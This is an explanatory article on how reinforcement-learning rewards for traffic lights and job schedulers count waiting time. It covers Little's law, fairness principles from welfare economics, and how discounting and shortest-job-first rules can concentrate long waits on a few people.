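# Who waits: why sums of waiting time ignore it, and how nonlinear penalties respond

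## How does a reinforcement-learning reward count waiting time?

Traffic lights, lifts and computing clusters make people or tasks wait when more arrive than the system can serve at once. Engineers judge these systems largely by how much waiting they cause. A growing body of research uses reinforcement learning to control them. In this form of machine learning, a program improves by trial and error, guided by a numerical score called the reward. Designers have to choose how the reward counts waiting, and they usually add up everyone's waiting time. This sum is the same whether ten people wait one minute each or one person waits ten minutes. Researchers in queueing theory, welfare economics and wireless engineering have developed measures that treat the two cases differently.

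### Queues and waits

*Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary* (Little, 2011) describes a queueing system as a stream of separate items that arrive at some rate, join one or more queues, eventually receive service and leave. The items may be cars at a toll booth, people in a cafeteria line or instructions inside a computer. Each item that joins is called an arrival, and whatever provides the service is called the server.

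A person's wait, w, is the total time they spend waiting before service. Someone still in the queue has no final wait yet, only an age, d, which is the time they have waited so far. For example, a driver who stopped at a red light 20 seconds ago and will be there for another 30 has an age of 20 seconds and will have a final wait of 50 seconds.

A road intersection fits this description. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach for Fair Traffic Signal Control* (Raeis and Leon-Garcia, 2021) models it as a server that has to divide its time between conflicting flows of traffic. North–south cars cannot cross while west–east cars are crossing, so each road has a red light while the other has a green one.

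### A traffic light as a learning agent

In reinforcement learning, the decision-maker is called the agent, and everything it acts on is called the environment. For a traffic light, the agent is the program that sets the signal, and the environment is the junction with its cars. At each time step, the agent receives a description of the situation, called the state, and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a single number, the reward.

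In Raeis and Leon-Garcia's controller, for example, the state consists of the queue length on each of the four incoming roads, the summed waiting times on each, and the direction that currently has green. The two possible actions are green for north–south and green for west–east. Each change requires three seconds of yellow, and the light must then stay the same for a minimum time, which prevents flickering and lets pedestrians cross.

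A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions: for each state, it gives the probability of each action. Training adjusts the policy to make the return as large as possible, where the return is the sum of the rewards from now on, usually with later rewards scaled down:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ (gamma) multiplies a reward once for each step of delay, so later rewards count less when γ is below 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of its full value. Setting γ = 1 turns discounting off, which makes sense when training runs in episodes, which have a beginning and an end.

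Waiting is bad, so rewards for it are negative. It is simpler to reverse the sign and call the result a penalty. The agent receives a penalty at each time step and tries to minimise the total over the episode.

### Adding up by step and by person

The simplest penalty for waiting subtracts one unit from the reward at each step for every person in the queue. Each step's penalty depends only on the length of the queue, not on how long anyone has waited, but the penalties add up to the sum of everyone's waits.

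This example has three cars and ten-second steps, and it leaves out the yellow light. The west–east light is green for the first four steps. Cars A and B arrive from the north at the start of steps 1 and 3, and both leave when the light changes after step 4. Car C arrives from the west just as its light turns red, waits one step, and leaves when the light changes back. In the table, 1 marks a step in which the car is waiting.

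| Step | Car A | Car B | Car C | Queue length (per-step cost) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 4 | 2 | 1 | 7 |

The agent's penalties in the right-hand column add up to 1 + 1 + 2 + 2 + 1 = 7. The drivers' waits in the bottom row add up to 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 steps, or 70 seconds. The totals must be equal because both count the same 1s.

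The general proof takes one line. Let eᵢₜ equal 1 if person i is waiting at step t, and 0 otherwise. The queue length at step t is then qₜ = Σᵢ eᵢₜ, person i's wait is wᵢ = Σₜ eᵢₜ, and since the order of addition makes no difference,

Σₜ qₜ = Σₜ Σᵢ eᵢₜ = Σᵢ Σₜ eᵢₜ = Σᵢ wᵢ.

Zheng, Zang and colleagues (2019) prove the result in this form in *Diagnosing Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control*, calling each 1 in the table a "waiting event". They then extend it to travel time. In their simplified model, a car's travel time is its wait plus the time it would need on an empty road, and the signal does not affect the second part. With a fixed set of cars, a policy that minimises the average queue length therefore also minimises the average travel time. This gave them a reason to drop the elaborate rewards then in use, which combined queue length, waiting time, delay and the number of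 signal changes using hand-picked weights. They found that small changes in those weights could produce very different results, and that designers had no principle for choosing them.

The identity depends on conditions that practical systems often relax. One is that γ equals 1. With γ = 0.9, the agent's total for the three cars falls from 7 to about 5.6, and car C's single step of waiting counts for only 0.66 because it comes last. The rows and columns still give the same total, but each column now adds up to a discounted wait. Cabrejas Egea and Connaughton (2020), in *Assessment of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Modal Urban Traffic Control*, trained their agents with a discount factor of 0.8, which reduces a penalty ten steps ahead to about a tenth of its weight.

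The episode also has to last until the queue is empty, because the total includes only part of the wait for anyone still in the queue when it ends. *Learning Scheduling Algorithms for Data Processing Clusters* (2018), which introduced a job scheduler called Decima, explains that if training episodes end at a predictable time, the agent can learn to put off large jobs until then, because it receives no penalty for leaving them unfinished. Decima's designers ended their episodes at random times instead.

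In *A Survey on Traffic Signal Control Methods*, Wei, Zheng and colleagues (2019) found that some researchers count a car as waiting when its speed drops below 0.1 metres per second, and others when its position does not change. A car that creeps forward in a jam may not count as waiting under either rule, even though the jam is delaying it.

### Little's law

The long-run version of this identity is Little's law, L = λW, where L is the average number of people in the queue, λ is their average arrival rate, and W is their average wait. Little explains why it holds: "An item in queue is also waiting." Each minute a customer spends in the queue adds one to the queue's count for that minute and one minute to the sum of the waits.

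The law is usually stated for long-run averages, but Little shows that it is exact over any finite period that starts and ends with an empty system. For the three cars, the average queue over five steps is 7/5 = 1.4 cars, the arrival rate is 3/5 = 0.6 cars per step, and the average wait is 7/3 steps. Multiplying the arrival rate by the average wait gives 0.6 × 7/3 = 1.4, which equals the average queue. The law does not require a steady arrival rate or a particular order of service.

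For a fixed arrival rate, the law leaves only one way to shorten the average queue, which is to shorten the average wait. That makes the length of the queue a convenient thing to charge for, in computing as well as on roads. Decima takes decisions at irregular moments, so after each one it pays the time elapsed since the last decision multiplied by the number of jobs in the system. Its designers appeal to Little's law to argue that this amounts to minimising the average time a job takes to complete. (Jobs in the system include those already running, so the total covers service as well as waiting.)

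*Resource Management with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2016) counts time the same way, in fixed steps, for a scheduler called DeepRM. With γ = 1, a penalty of one unit per unfinished job per step adds up to the sum of completion times. In the main experiments, the penalty at each step is instead 1/T for a job that needs T steps of work, so the total is the sum of slowdowns, meaning each job's completion time divided by the time it would ideally take. Each step of delay therefore adds a tenth as much for a ten-step job as for a one-step job. Time still enters the sum linearly, since a job's hundredth step in the system adds as much as its first.

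### Why designers charge at every step

Some designers who want a low total waiting time give the agent that total only when the episode ends. *RLScheduler* (2019), a scheduler for supercomputer jobs, gives a reward of zero after every decision except the last, because the average waiting time of a sequence of jobs cannot be calculated until every job has been scheduled. After the last decision, the agent receives the actual average.

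However, such a reward gives little information about which decisions were good. Raeis and Leon-Garcia identify two difficulties. A car's total wait is unknown until the car passes the junction, so no reward can use it before then. Even if the wait were known in advance, several actions would have contributed to it, and there is no obvious way to divide responsibility among them. Reinforcement-learning researchers call this the credit assignment problem. Car A's four steps of waiting resulted from four separate decisions to leave west–east on green. A penalty of 4 on its departure would arrive just after the one decision that helped it. The per-step penalty instead assigns one unit to each of the four decisions at the time.

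For traffic lights, *Back to Basics* (2021) similarly argues that average travel time is available only at the end of a simulation run, which makes it an extremely sparse and delayed reward, and that outside a simulator it is often not available at all. Total queue length stands in for it, and is approximately proportional to travel time if one neglects changes of speed. Wei and colleagues add that a signal controller usually does not know where a car is going, and that several junctions may have affected its trip by the time it ends. A single junction can measure queue length immediately, and *Assessment of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning Traffic Signal Control* (2020) points out that this needs only induction loops, the wire coils under the road surface that detect vehicles.

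Penalising queues is convenient enough that designers do it even when their goal is something else. *Learning to schedule job-shop problems* (2021) aims to minimise the makespan, the time at which the last job in a factory finishes, but its per-step cost is the number of waiting jobs. The paper justifies this cost on the grounds that it is strongly associated with the makespan and gives the agent a useful signal at every step. Adding up the waiting jobs over all steps gives the sum of waits, which is a different quantity from the makespan.

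### What traffic-signal researchers charge for

Queue length was the most common component of traffic-signal rewards in 2019, when Wei and colleagues listed 26 works that used it and 10 that used waiting time (some used both). *Human-Centric Traffic Signal Control for Equity* (Zhang, Nassir and colleagues, 2026) reviews 44 papers on controlling several junctions at once. Among these, the most common reward is queue length alone, used in eleven or twelve papers (the review's text and table differ by one). The next most common, used in five, combines queue length with waiting time. Only two of the 44 papers count anyone outside private vehicles, such as pedestrians.

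The popularity has some experimental support. Cabrejas Egea and Connaughton compared 30 reward functions on a simulated junction in Greater Manchester, which they calibrated with three and a half months of sensor data, and measured how long vehicles and pedestrians waited under each. Rewards for average speed came out best, with queue length close behind. Their waiting-time reward charged for the time that everyone had spent in the queue since the last action, which is nearly the queue-length cost under another name. (Other designs charge for whole accumulated waits, or for the change in them between steps, and these add up to different totals.)

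*Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (2026) tests a controller whose reward includes the two common penalties, one for waiting time and one for queue length. Removing the waiting-time penalty raised average delay by 10.3%, and removing the queue penalty raised it by 17.5%. Removing both raised it by 175.5%, to 76.61 seconds per vehicle, compared with 49.11 seconds for a light on a fixed timetable. Either penalty alone prevents most of the delay added by removing both, as one would expect, since waiting time and queue length measure much the same thing.

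These results concern averages, which can hide differences between individual waits. In *Little's Law*, Little and Graves (2008) give the example of a wine lover who buys 96 bottles a year and has 160 in her cellar on average, so that a bottle stays for an average of 160/96, or about 1.67 years. They suggest that she can age special bottles by holding them longer than the others, without changing the average. Waits at a junction can be just as uneven. Raeis and Leon-Garcia warn that a queue-length reward can minimise total waiting and still leave some vehicles with intolerable waits, because it ignores how long each has already been there. In the table, the agent's cost comes entirely from the queue lengths in the right-hand column, so it doesn't reflect how the total wait is divided among A, B and C, whose individual waits are in the bottom row.

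## Why can a sum of waiting times not tell who waited?

Suppose that four drivers each wait five minutes. On another day, three of them go straight through and the fourth waits 20 minutes. The waits are (5, 5, 5, 5) on the first day and (0, 0, 0, 20) on the second. Both add up to 20, so an agent penalized for total waiting time receives the same penalty on both days. Its objective is a linear sum, in which every minute of waiting counts the same. For a given total, the penalty doesn't depend on which driver waits, and this is desirable because a controller should treat drivers alike. The problem is that the penalty also doesn't depend on how unequal the waits are.

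### Swapping waits and moving minutes

If the first and fourth people swap waits, (0, 0, 0, 20) becomes (20, 0, 0, 0). The total stays at 20 because addition ignores order. Philosophers call this kind of impartiality Anonymity, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) defines as the condition that two outcomes are equally good if one merely rearranges the other's levels of well-being among the same people. Siddique, Weng and Zimmer (2020), in *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning*, ask for something similar from a learning agent, which should give similar treatment to users with identical characteristics.

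Moving minutes from one person to another leaves the sum unchanged. If four people's waits are (5, 5, 5, 5), moving the first person's five minutes to the fourth gives (0, 5, 5, 10). Moving the second person's minutes to the fourth as well gives (0, 0, 5, 15), and moving the third's gives (0, 0, 0, 20). The total is 20 throughout. In general, if one person's wait falls by ε minutes and another's rises by ε, the sum changes by −ε + ε = 0. The lengths of the two waits do not appear in this calculation, so the result is the same whether the person given the extra minutes had been waiting for one minute or an hour.

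Welfare economists have a condition that rules out this indifference, the Pigou-Dalton principle. It holds that a transfer of well-being from a better-off person to a worse-off one is an improvement, provided that it narrows the gap between them, loses nothing on the way and affects nobody else. Since waiting is a burden, the transfer runs the other way for waits, and the person with the long wait hands some minutes to the person with the short one. Adapting the formal version in Siddique and colleagues' paper to waits gives this:

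if wᵢ > wⱼ and 0 < ε < wᵢ − wⱼ, then changing the two waits to wᵢ − ε and wⱼ + ε is an improvement.

ε needs an upper limit because if it equalled the whole difference, the two people would swap waiting times, and if it were larger, their times would end up further apart than they began.

Each of the three moves above, when reversed, is a transfer of this kind. The principle therefore ranks (5, 5, 5, 5) above (0, 0, 0, 20), while the sum ranks them as equal. A linear sum satisfies the weaker condition that such a transfer should never count as a loss, but it fails the strict principle because it never counts the transfer as a gain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy identifies the strict principle as the axiom that separates utilitarianism, which adds up well-being, from prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to gains and losses for people who are badly off.

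The encyclopedia's principle concerns well-being over a whole lifetime, and a wait at a junction is a very small part of that. Applying the principle to waits assumes that the person who waits longer is worse off, which can be false. Five minutes may matter more to a surgeon on the way to an emergency than 20 minutes to someone out for a drive. But a controller that measures only how long each person has waited cannot detect such differences, and the assumption is reasonable for people who are otherwise alike.

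### Who goes next at a counter

The same pair of lists can come from a single counter where every customer takes five minutes to serve. Customer A arrives just as the server starts on someone else. B, C and D arrive 5, 10 and 15 minutes later, each just before the server chooses the next customer. The server calls whoever arrived earliest under first-come-first-served, and whoever arrived most recently under last-come-first-served.

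| Customer | Arrives at minute | Service starts, first-come-first-served | Wait | Service starts, last-come-first-served | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 5 | 5 | 20 | 20 |
| B | 5 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| C | 10 | 15 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| D | 15 | 20 | 5 | 15 | 0 |
| Total | | | 20 | | 20 |

Under both rules, exactly one customer is waiting at any moment during these 20 minutes. An agent penalized for queue length therefore receives the same penalty at every step under either rule, so the discounted totals are equal for any discount factor. Including each customer's age in the state would not help, because the penalty would still not depend on it. Training therefore favors neither rule, and which one the agent learns is an accident. If a fifth customer arrived at minute 20, the last-come-first-served rule would keep A waiting even longer.

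The totals match because each wait is the time when service starts minus the time of arrival, so the sum of the waits is the sum of the starting times minus the sum of the arrival times. When all jobs take equally long, the order of service determines who gets which starting time but does not change the set of starting times.

When jobs differ in length, the choice of customer affects when the next service can start. Suzuki and Hayashi (1970), in *On Queue Disciplines*, prove that the expected wait is still the same whichever customer is served next, provided that job lengths are independent of each other and nobody leaves before being served. The server must also never idle while someone is waiting, never interrupt a job, and not know how long any remaining job will take. The equality applies to long-run averages, so over a short run either first-come-first-served or last-come-first-served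 can give the lower total. In one of their examples, eight customers spend a total of 52 time units in the system under first-come-first-served and 54 under last-come-first-served. In another, with five customers, the totals are 45 and 43.

The last of the four conditions matters a great deal, because a server that knows the job lengths can reduce the total by taking short jobs first. Hyytiä and Righter point out that minimising mean delay makes it acceptable to delay one job a lot if others get through sooner.

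### Equal means, unequal spreads

In 1962 John Kingman proved that, among orders of service with the same mean wait, first-come-first-served has the smallest variance (the average squared distance of a wait from the mean). Kapadia, in *The general N server finite queue*, lists the proof's conditions: no server idles while customers wait, the queue is certain to empty again and again, and arrivals are independent of service times. The result does not depend on a particular pattern of arrivals or job lengths. *A Bound on the Variance of the Waiting Time in a Queueing System* (2011) shows that last-come-first-served has the largest variance under the same conditions, which *Analysis of an M/M/1 Queue Using Fixed Order of Search* (2011) credits to Tambouratzis.

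With equal job lengths, the reason is easy to see from two customers. One arrives at time a₁ and the other later, at a₂. Both are present when the server becomes free at s₁, and whoever loses out goes at s₂. In order of arrival, their waits are s₁ − a₁ and s₂ − a₂. If the later arrival overtakes, the waits are s₂ − a₁ and s₁ − a₂. Both pairs have the same sum, but overtaking raises the sum of the squares by

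2(s₂ − s₁)(a₂ − a₁),

which is always positive. For instance, with arrivals at minutes 0 and 2 and services starting at minutes 5 and 10, the waits are 5 and 8 in order of arrival, and 10 and 3 after overtaking. The sum is 13 either way, while the squares add up to 89 in the first case and 109 in the second.

Overtaking also widens the gap between the two waits, here from three minutes to seven, so undoing it is a Pigou-Dalton transfer. When all jobs take equally long, a manager could turn any order of service into first-come-first-served through a series of these transfers. Each one improves the order by the Pigou-Dalton principle without changing the sum of the waits.

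For one widely used model, there is an exact formula for how much the order matters. Customers arrive independently at a constant average rate (a Poisson process), a single server works through them, and job lengths can follow any distribution. Queueing theorists call this an M/G/1 queue. Let ρ be the share of time the server is busy, which has to be below 1 for the queue to stay stable, and write E(W²) for the average squared wait, known as the second moment. Then

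E(W²) under last-come-first-served = E(W²) under first-come-first-served ÷ (1 − ρ)

E(W²) under random order = E(W²) under first-come-first-served ÷ (1 − ρ/2).

According to a review that gives both relations, *Second moment relationships for waiting times in queueing systems with Poisson input* (1991) extends them to some related queues, such as those whose server takes breaks. In *On the M/G/1 Queue with Rest Periods and Certain Service-Independent Queueing Disciplines* (1983), Scholl and Kleinrock find the same relations for a server with breaks and credit Lajos Takács with the original result. The formulas require that the order of service not depend on job length and that the server finish each job it starts.

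Compared with first-come-first-served, last-come-first-served doubles the average squared wait when the server is busy half the time (ρ = 0.5) and multiplies it by ten when the server is busy 90% of the time (ρ = 0.9). The table below assumes that job lengths are exponentially distributed with a mean of one minute, so the time a job has already taken doesn't help predict how much longer it will last. The mean wait is then ρ/(1 − ρ) minutes, and the average squared wait under first-come-first-served is 2ρ/(1 − ρ)².

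| Order of service at ρ = 0.9 | Mean wait (minutes) | Average squared wait | Variance | Standard deviation (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-come-first-served | 9 | 180 | 99 | 9.9 |
| Random order | 9 | 327 | 246 | 15.7 |
| Last-come-first-served | 9 | 1,800 | 1,719 | 41.5 |

The variance is the average squared wait minus the square of the mean, which is 81 in every row. Because the 81 stays fixed, a tenfold increase in the average squared wait raises the variance to about 17 times its value under first-come-first-served.

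A separate calculation confirms the 1,800. Under last-come-first-served, a customer who finds the server busy waits until the server finishes the current job and serves everyone who arrives in the meantime. This takes as long as a busy period, the stretch from when the server starts work to when it next runs out of customers. Busy periods in this example average 10 minutes, but a few are very long, so the average squared length is 2,000. Nine customers in ten find the server busy, so the mean wait is 0.9 × 10 = 9 minutes and the average squared wait is 0.9 × 2,000 = 1,800.

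For a thousand customers, each of the three rules causes about 9,000 minutes of waiting in total. Finch (2022), in *M/D/1 Queues with LIFO and SIRO Policies*, calls first-come-first-served "plainly fair" and says last-come-first-served "seems patently unfair". An agent that minimises the linear sum has no basis for choosing between them.

### Does a linear sum treat everyone equally?

The sum counts a minute of one person's time exactly as much as a minute of anyone else's, but this impartiality is no reason to prefer it, because other rules are just as impartial. The encyclopedia describes several ways of ranking outcomes that favour the worse off and still satisfy Anonymity, which means that swapping two people's positions makes no difference to the ranking. One of them, leximin, compares the worst-off people first and the next worst off only to break ties.

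The sum's distinctive further assumption is that a minute counts the same however long the person has already waited. This may be right for some costs, such as wages lost at a fixed hourly rate, but there are two separate reasons to reject it as a general rule. The twentieth minute may be more unpleasant or harmful than the first, which is the usual argument for squaring waits. Or the minutes may be equally unpleasant, but relief may matter more for the person who is worst off, as prioritarians hold.

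According to a theorem in the encyclopedia's entry, a ranking can always be written as total well-being minus some measure of inequality if it satisfies four conditions: Anonymity, the Pigou-Dalton principle, a continuity condition that excludes sudden jumps, and the requirement that making someone better off without making anyone else worse off is an improvement. For waits, this means total waiting time plus a penalty for inequality. A linear sum sets that penalty to zero, so it ignores how the waiting is distributed.

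Variance is an obvious candidate for the measure. In *On measuring fairness in queues*, Avi-Itzhak and Levy (2004) start from axioms about the order of service when all jobs take equally long, generalise the resulting measure, and conclude that the variance of the waiting time can measure fairness for a wide class of service orders. In *Locality of reference and the use of Sojourn time variance*, Raz, Avi-Itzhak and Levy object that variance is not local to the busy period in which it is measured. The difference between a two-minute wait on a quiet morning and a 20-minute wait in the evening rush raises the variance, even though the two customers never competed for the server.

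Variance also cannot replace the total. If all four people wait 20 minutes, the variance is zero, although three of them are worse off than in (0, 0, 0, 20) and nobody is better off. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this kind of problem the Levelling Down Objection to egalitarianism. The problem does not affect the comparison of service orders above, because their mean waits are equal, but an agent that could lengthen the waits would need to be penalized for the total as well.

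In *Consumers' waiting in queues*, Zhou and Soman (2008) report that earlier research had found social justice to be an important part of how customers experience a wait. They argue that customers care first about whether service follows the order of arrival and, when it does, also about whether everyone waits about equally long. Someone who arrives just behind a large group may be less satisfied than others even though nobody has jumped the queue, provided that they notice the difference and can blame the business for it. Three studies supported these predictions.

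These findings suggest that variance misses part of what customers object to. If one customer arrives ten seconds after another and is served first, a₂ − a₁ is tiny and the variance barely rises, but the earlier customer may still mind a great deal. The findings are about satisfaction, so they do not settle what a fair distribution is.

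## When does the sum favour making a few people wait?

An agent that minimises total waiting time is indifferent between waits of (5, 5, 5, 5) and (0, 0, 0, 20), but the indifference disappears as soon as one option saves any time at all. Suppose that a controller can choose among three plans for four people, with waits in minutes:

| Plan | A | B | C | D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 24 |
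| Mixed | 4 | 4 | 4 | 10 | 22 |
| Concentrated | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |

The agent chooses the concentrated plan. Compared with the even plan, the concentrated plan shortens the waits of A, B and C by six minutes each and lengthens D's by 14, so the total falls by four minutes. The Pigou-Dalton principle does not rule this out, because it only covers transfers that leave the total unchanged.

D's wait can grow without limit as long as the others gain more in total. If a change in signal timing saves a thousand drivers one second each, the agent will make the change even if another driver has to wait 16 minutes longer, because the 1,000 seconds saved are more than the 960 added.

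An agent that minimises the sum of waiting times chooses the plan with the lowest total, however evenly the waits are spread, so how often it makes a few people wait depends on how often that saves time. Suzuki and Hayashi's result that the order of service does not affect the average wait assumed a server that never idles while someone is waiting and does not know how long jobs will take. A traffic light serves nobody while it changes, and many computer schedulers know or can guess how long a job will take. In both cases, making a few people wait can lower the total. Discounting can make the agent prefer concentrated waits even when the total is the same or higher.

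### Stopping a main road for one car

Suppose that one car is waiting on a side road while the main road has a green light and receives one car per second. To let the side-road car go, the signal has to stop the main road for 20 seconds, which covers the yellow lights and the minimum green time. The main-road queue grows to one car after one second, two cars after two seconds and 20 cars after 20 seconds. At one unit of penalty per waiting car per second, this costs

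1 + 2 + 3 + … + 20 = 210 car-seconds.

With a discount factor of γ = 0.99 per second, the cost is

1(0.99) + 2(0.99)² + 3(0.99)³ + … + 20(0.99)²⁰ ≈ 183.

If the signal never changes, the side-road car adds one unit every second forever, but the discounted total is at most

1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100.

Leaving the car there adds less to the total waiting time than serving it would, so the agent never serves it. This is starvation, where a person or group waits without limit while others are served.

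How long the car has already waited does not affect the agent's choice, because the penalties for that time are the same whatever the agent does next. After an hour, stopping the main road still adds 183 to the total penalty, and leaving the car waiting still adds 100 from that moment on. The time already waited would matter only if the penalty rate rose the longer a car waited.

The agent never serves the car, because postponing the change by another second always lowers the total. Each second of postponement adds one unit for the waiting car, but it also delays the 183 units from changing the light, which reduces them by 1%, or 1.83 units. If two cars were waiting, each second would add two units, which is more than the reduction, and the agent would change the light immediately.

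The example makes two simplifications, and correcting them moves the result in opposite directions. First, it assumes that no second car ever arrives on the side road. On a real road one eventually does, though it could take a long time on a quiet road at night, and in this model its arrival ends the first driver's wait. Second, the example assumes that the main-road queue disappears as soon as its light turns green again. If cars instead leave at two per second while new ones keep arriving at one per second, the queue takes about another 20 seconds to clear. The discounted cost of stopping the main road then rises from 183 to about 328, and the agent would leave three cars on the side road indefinitely.

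The result also depends heavily on the discount factor γ. Without discounting, stopping the main road adds 210 to the penalty and leaving the car waiting adds one per second, so the agent serves the car unless the episode will end within 210 seconds. At γ = 0.995, the discounted penalties are 196 for stopping the main road and 200 for leaving the car, so the agent serves it. Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.995 therefore changes whether the driver ever gets a green light. At the discount factor of 0.8 that Cabrejas Egea and Connaughton used for their agents, a car that waits forever adds at most five units to a queue-length penalty, although a step in their simulation may not be one second.

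Ending training episodes at random, as in Decima's training, can have the same effect as discounting. If each second has a 1% chance of being the episode's last, the expected penalty for leaving the car waiting is again 100 units, even with γ = 1.

### Discounting makes long waits cheap

The limit of 100 units comes from a general property of discounting. For someone who arrives now and waits w steps, the discounted cost is

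1 + γ + γ² + … + γʷ⁻¹ = (1 − γʷ)/(1 − γ).

Another step of waiting adds γʷ, which shrinks as the wait gets longer. At γ = 0.9, the costs are:

| Wait so far (steps) | Discounted cost | Cost of one more step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 4.10 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 6.51 | 0.35 |
| 20 | 8.78 | 0.12 |
| Forever | 10.00 | 0 |

This is the opposite of a convex penalty, under which each extra step costs more than the one before.

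For example, two people arrive at a stop together. A shuttle can collect both of them after five steps, or a taxi can take one immediately and return for the other after ten. The waits are (5, 5) with the shuttle and (0, 10) with the taxi, which total 10 either way. At γ = 0.9, the discounted total is 8.19 with the shuttle and 6.51 with the taxi, so the agent sends the taxi.

The agent would still send the taxi if the return trip took 16 steps. The discounted penalty would be 8.15, slightly less than the shuttle's, although the total wait would have risen from 10 to 16. With three people at the stop, the shuttle's penalty would be 12.29. Since the penalty for a single wait can't exceed 10, the agent would take two of them immediately and never come back for the third, rather than send the shuttle.

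With the shuttle, two people wait for five steps, while with the taxi, one person waits for ten. Discounting favours the taxi because half of its penalty comes after the shuttle's penalty would have ended. In the earlier counter example, discounting favoured neither order of service because neither postponed any of the penalty.

The effect is small when waits are short compared with 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 steps at γ = 0.9 and 100 steps at γ = 0.99. At γ = 0.99, the discounted sum is 9.80 for the shuttle and 9.56 for the taxi.

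### Taking short jobs first

When jobs differ in length, the agent has a reason to concentrate waiting even without discounting. If one customer needs a minute and another needs ten, serving the short job first makes the other customer wait one minute instead of the ten that the short job would wait if it went second. Whenever a longer job comes directly before a shorter one, swapping them reduces the sum of the waits by the difference in their lengths. Repeating these swaps leads to shortest-job-first, the order with the lowest sum for any fixed group of jobs.

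A server that can interrupt its work does better still by always running the job with the least work left, a policy called shortest-remaining-processing-time (SRPT). Harchol-Balter and Scully state in *The most common queueing theory questions asked by computer systems practitioners* that SRPT minimises the average delay on a single server for any stream of arrivals.

Some jobs are worse to delay than others. Let c be the penalty for delaying a job by one minute and s its length in minutes. If job 1 goes first, job 2 waits s₁ minutes, for a penalty of c₂s₁. If job 2 goes first, the penalty is c₁s₂. Job 1 should therefore go first when c₁/s₁ is larger than c₂/s₂. Queueing theorists write μ for the service rate, the number of jobs of a given type the server can finish per minute, which is 1 divided by their average length. Under the resulting cμ rule, the server always takes the available job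 with the highest product of c and μ. Harchol-Balter and Scully note that the rule is optimal in many settings, including the M/G/1 queue, but not in the worst case.

When every minute of waiting costs the same, the cμ rule reduces to taking short jobs first. Even a job that is twice as costly to delay goes last if it takes ten times as long. The rule contains no term for how long anyone has waited, just as the side-road car's age did not matter to the traffic agent. (Lee, Namkoong and Zeng (2024), in *Design and Scheduling of an AI-based Queueing System*, describe a generalised rule for convex costs that does use the age of the oldest job.)

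Suppose a server has an hour of unfinished work. That could mean 60 people waiting with one-minute jobs or six waiting with ten-minute jobs. As long as the server keeps working, the order of the jobs barely affects how much work is left, but it does affect which jobs are left. An agent penalised for the number of people in the queue will clear the short jobs and leave the long ones, because this leaves the fewest people waiting.

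Budhiraja, Ghosh and Liu (2019), in *Dynamic Scheduling for Markov Modulated Single-server Multiclass Queueing Systems in Heavy Traffic*, give a mathematical version of this result. They study one server with several classes of jobs, whose arrival rates (and in one case service rates) fluctuate with outside conditions, as weather affects wireless transmission. The cost is linear in the number of jobs of each class and discounted over time. They prove that a cμ rule based on average service rates comes arbitrarily close to the lowest possible cost as the workload approaches the server's capacity. In the limiting problem they use to derive the rule, the optimal policy assigns all the waiting to the class with the lowest cμ and keeps every other queue at zero.

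### How much do long jobs lose?

Taking short jobs first can even reduce the longest wait. With one ten-minute job and three one-minute jobs, the waits are 0, 10, 11 and 12 minutes if the long job goes first, and 0, 1, 2 and 3 minutes if it goes last. Moving the long job to the end makes its customer wait three minutes instead of none, but cuts the longest wait from 12 minutes to 3.

The danger is that new short jobs may keep arriving and overtaking the long one. Suppose that short jobs arrive at random and take up a share ρ of the server's time. While the server does one minute of the work ahead of the long job, ρ minutes of new short work arrive on average and also go ahead. While the server does that, another ρ² minutes arrive, and so on. The long job therefore waits an average of

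1 + ρ + ρ² + … = 1/(1 − ρ)

minutes for every minute of work that was ahead of it when it arrived. If short jobs take up half the server's time, this doubles the long job's wait. If they take up 90%, it makes the wait ten times as long, and as ρ approaches 1, the wait grows without limit.

In practice, the loss may be small. *Analysis of SRPT Scheduling* (Bansal and Harchol-Balter, 2001) compared SRPT with processor sharing, in which the server divides its time equally among all the jobs present. Many engineers considered processor sharing fair because jobs of every size have the same expected slowdown, and they avoided SRPT because they believed it helped small jobs at the expense of large ones. Bansal and Harchol-Balter found that the unfairness was "surprisingly small". Their analysis assumed random (Poisson) arrivals at a single server and emphasised heavy-tailed job sizes, where most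 jobs are small but a tiny fraction of very large ones makes up much of the total work.

In *Size-based Scheduling to Improve Web Performance*, Harchol-Balter, Schroeder and colleagues explain why a heavy-tailed size distribution protects most large jobs. Under SRPT, a file request near the top of that distribution competes only with smaller requests, which may account for less than half of the work. Under processor sharing, it also shares the server with the few larger requests. The largest request has to wait for all the others, but if the server is not too busy, a gap soon appears. Once the request starts running, its remaining size shrinks and its priority rises.

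They tested this on a web server with the traffic from one busy hour of the 1998 football World Cup, about a million requests. At high loads, giving priority to small files reduced the mean response time to between a third and an eighth of its previous value. Even with the server's connection 95% busy, the highest load they tested, only 500 requests finished later than when all requests shared the connection. In a version where each user made several requests in a row, the largest 1% of requests took 1.09 seconds on average, compared with 1.12 under sharing. The largest request took 9.5 seconds instead of 8.0.

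The server in this test approximated SRPT by sorting requests into six priority levels, with every file larger than about 50 kilobytes in the lowest. The researchers advise setting this boundary low enough that the largest 0.5% to 1% of requests share a level, because otherwise the very largest could starve. They also cite a proof by Bender and colleagues that SRPT can slow large files down by an arbitrarily large factor under the worst possible pattern of arrivals. The reassuring results therefore depend on ordinary arrivals and some spare capacity. Harchol-Balter and Scully likewise say that the server must not be too busy.

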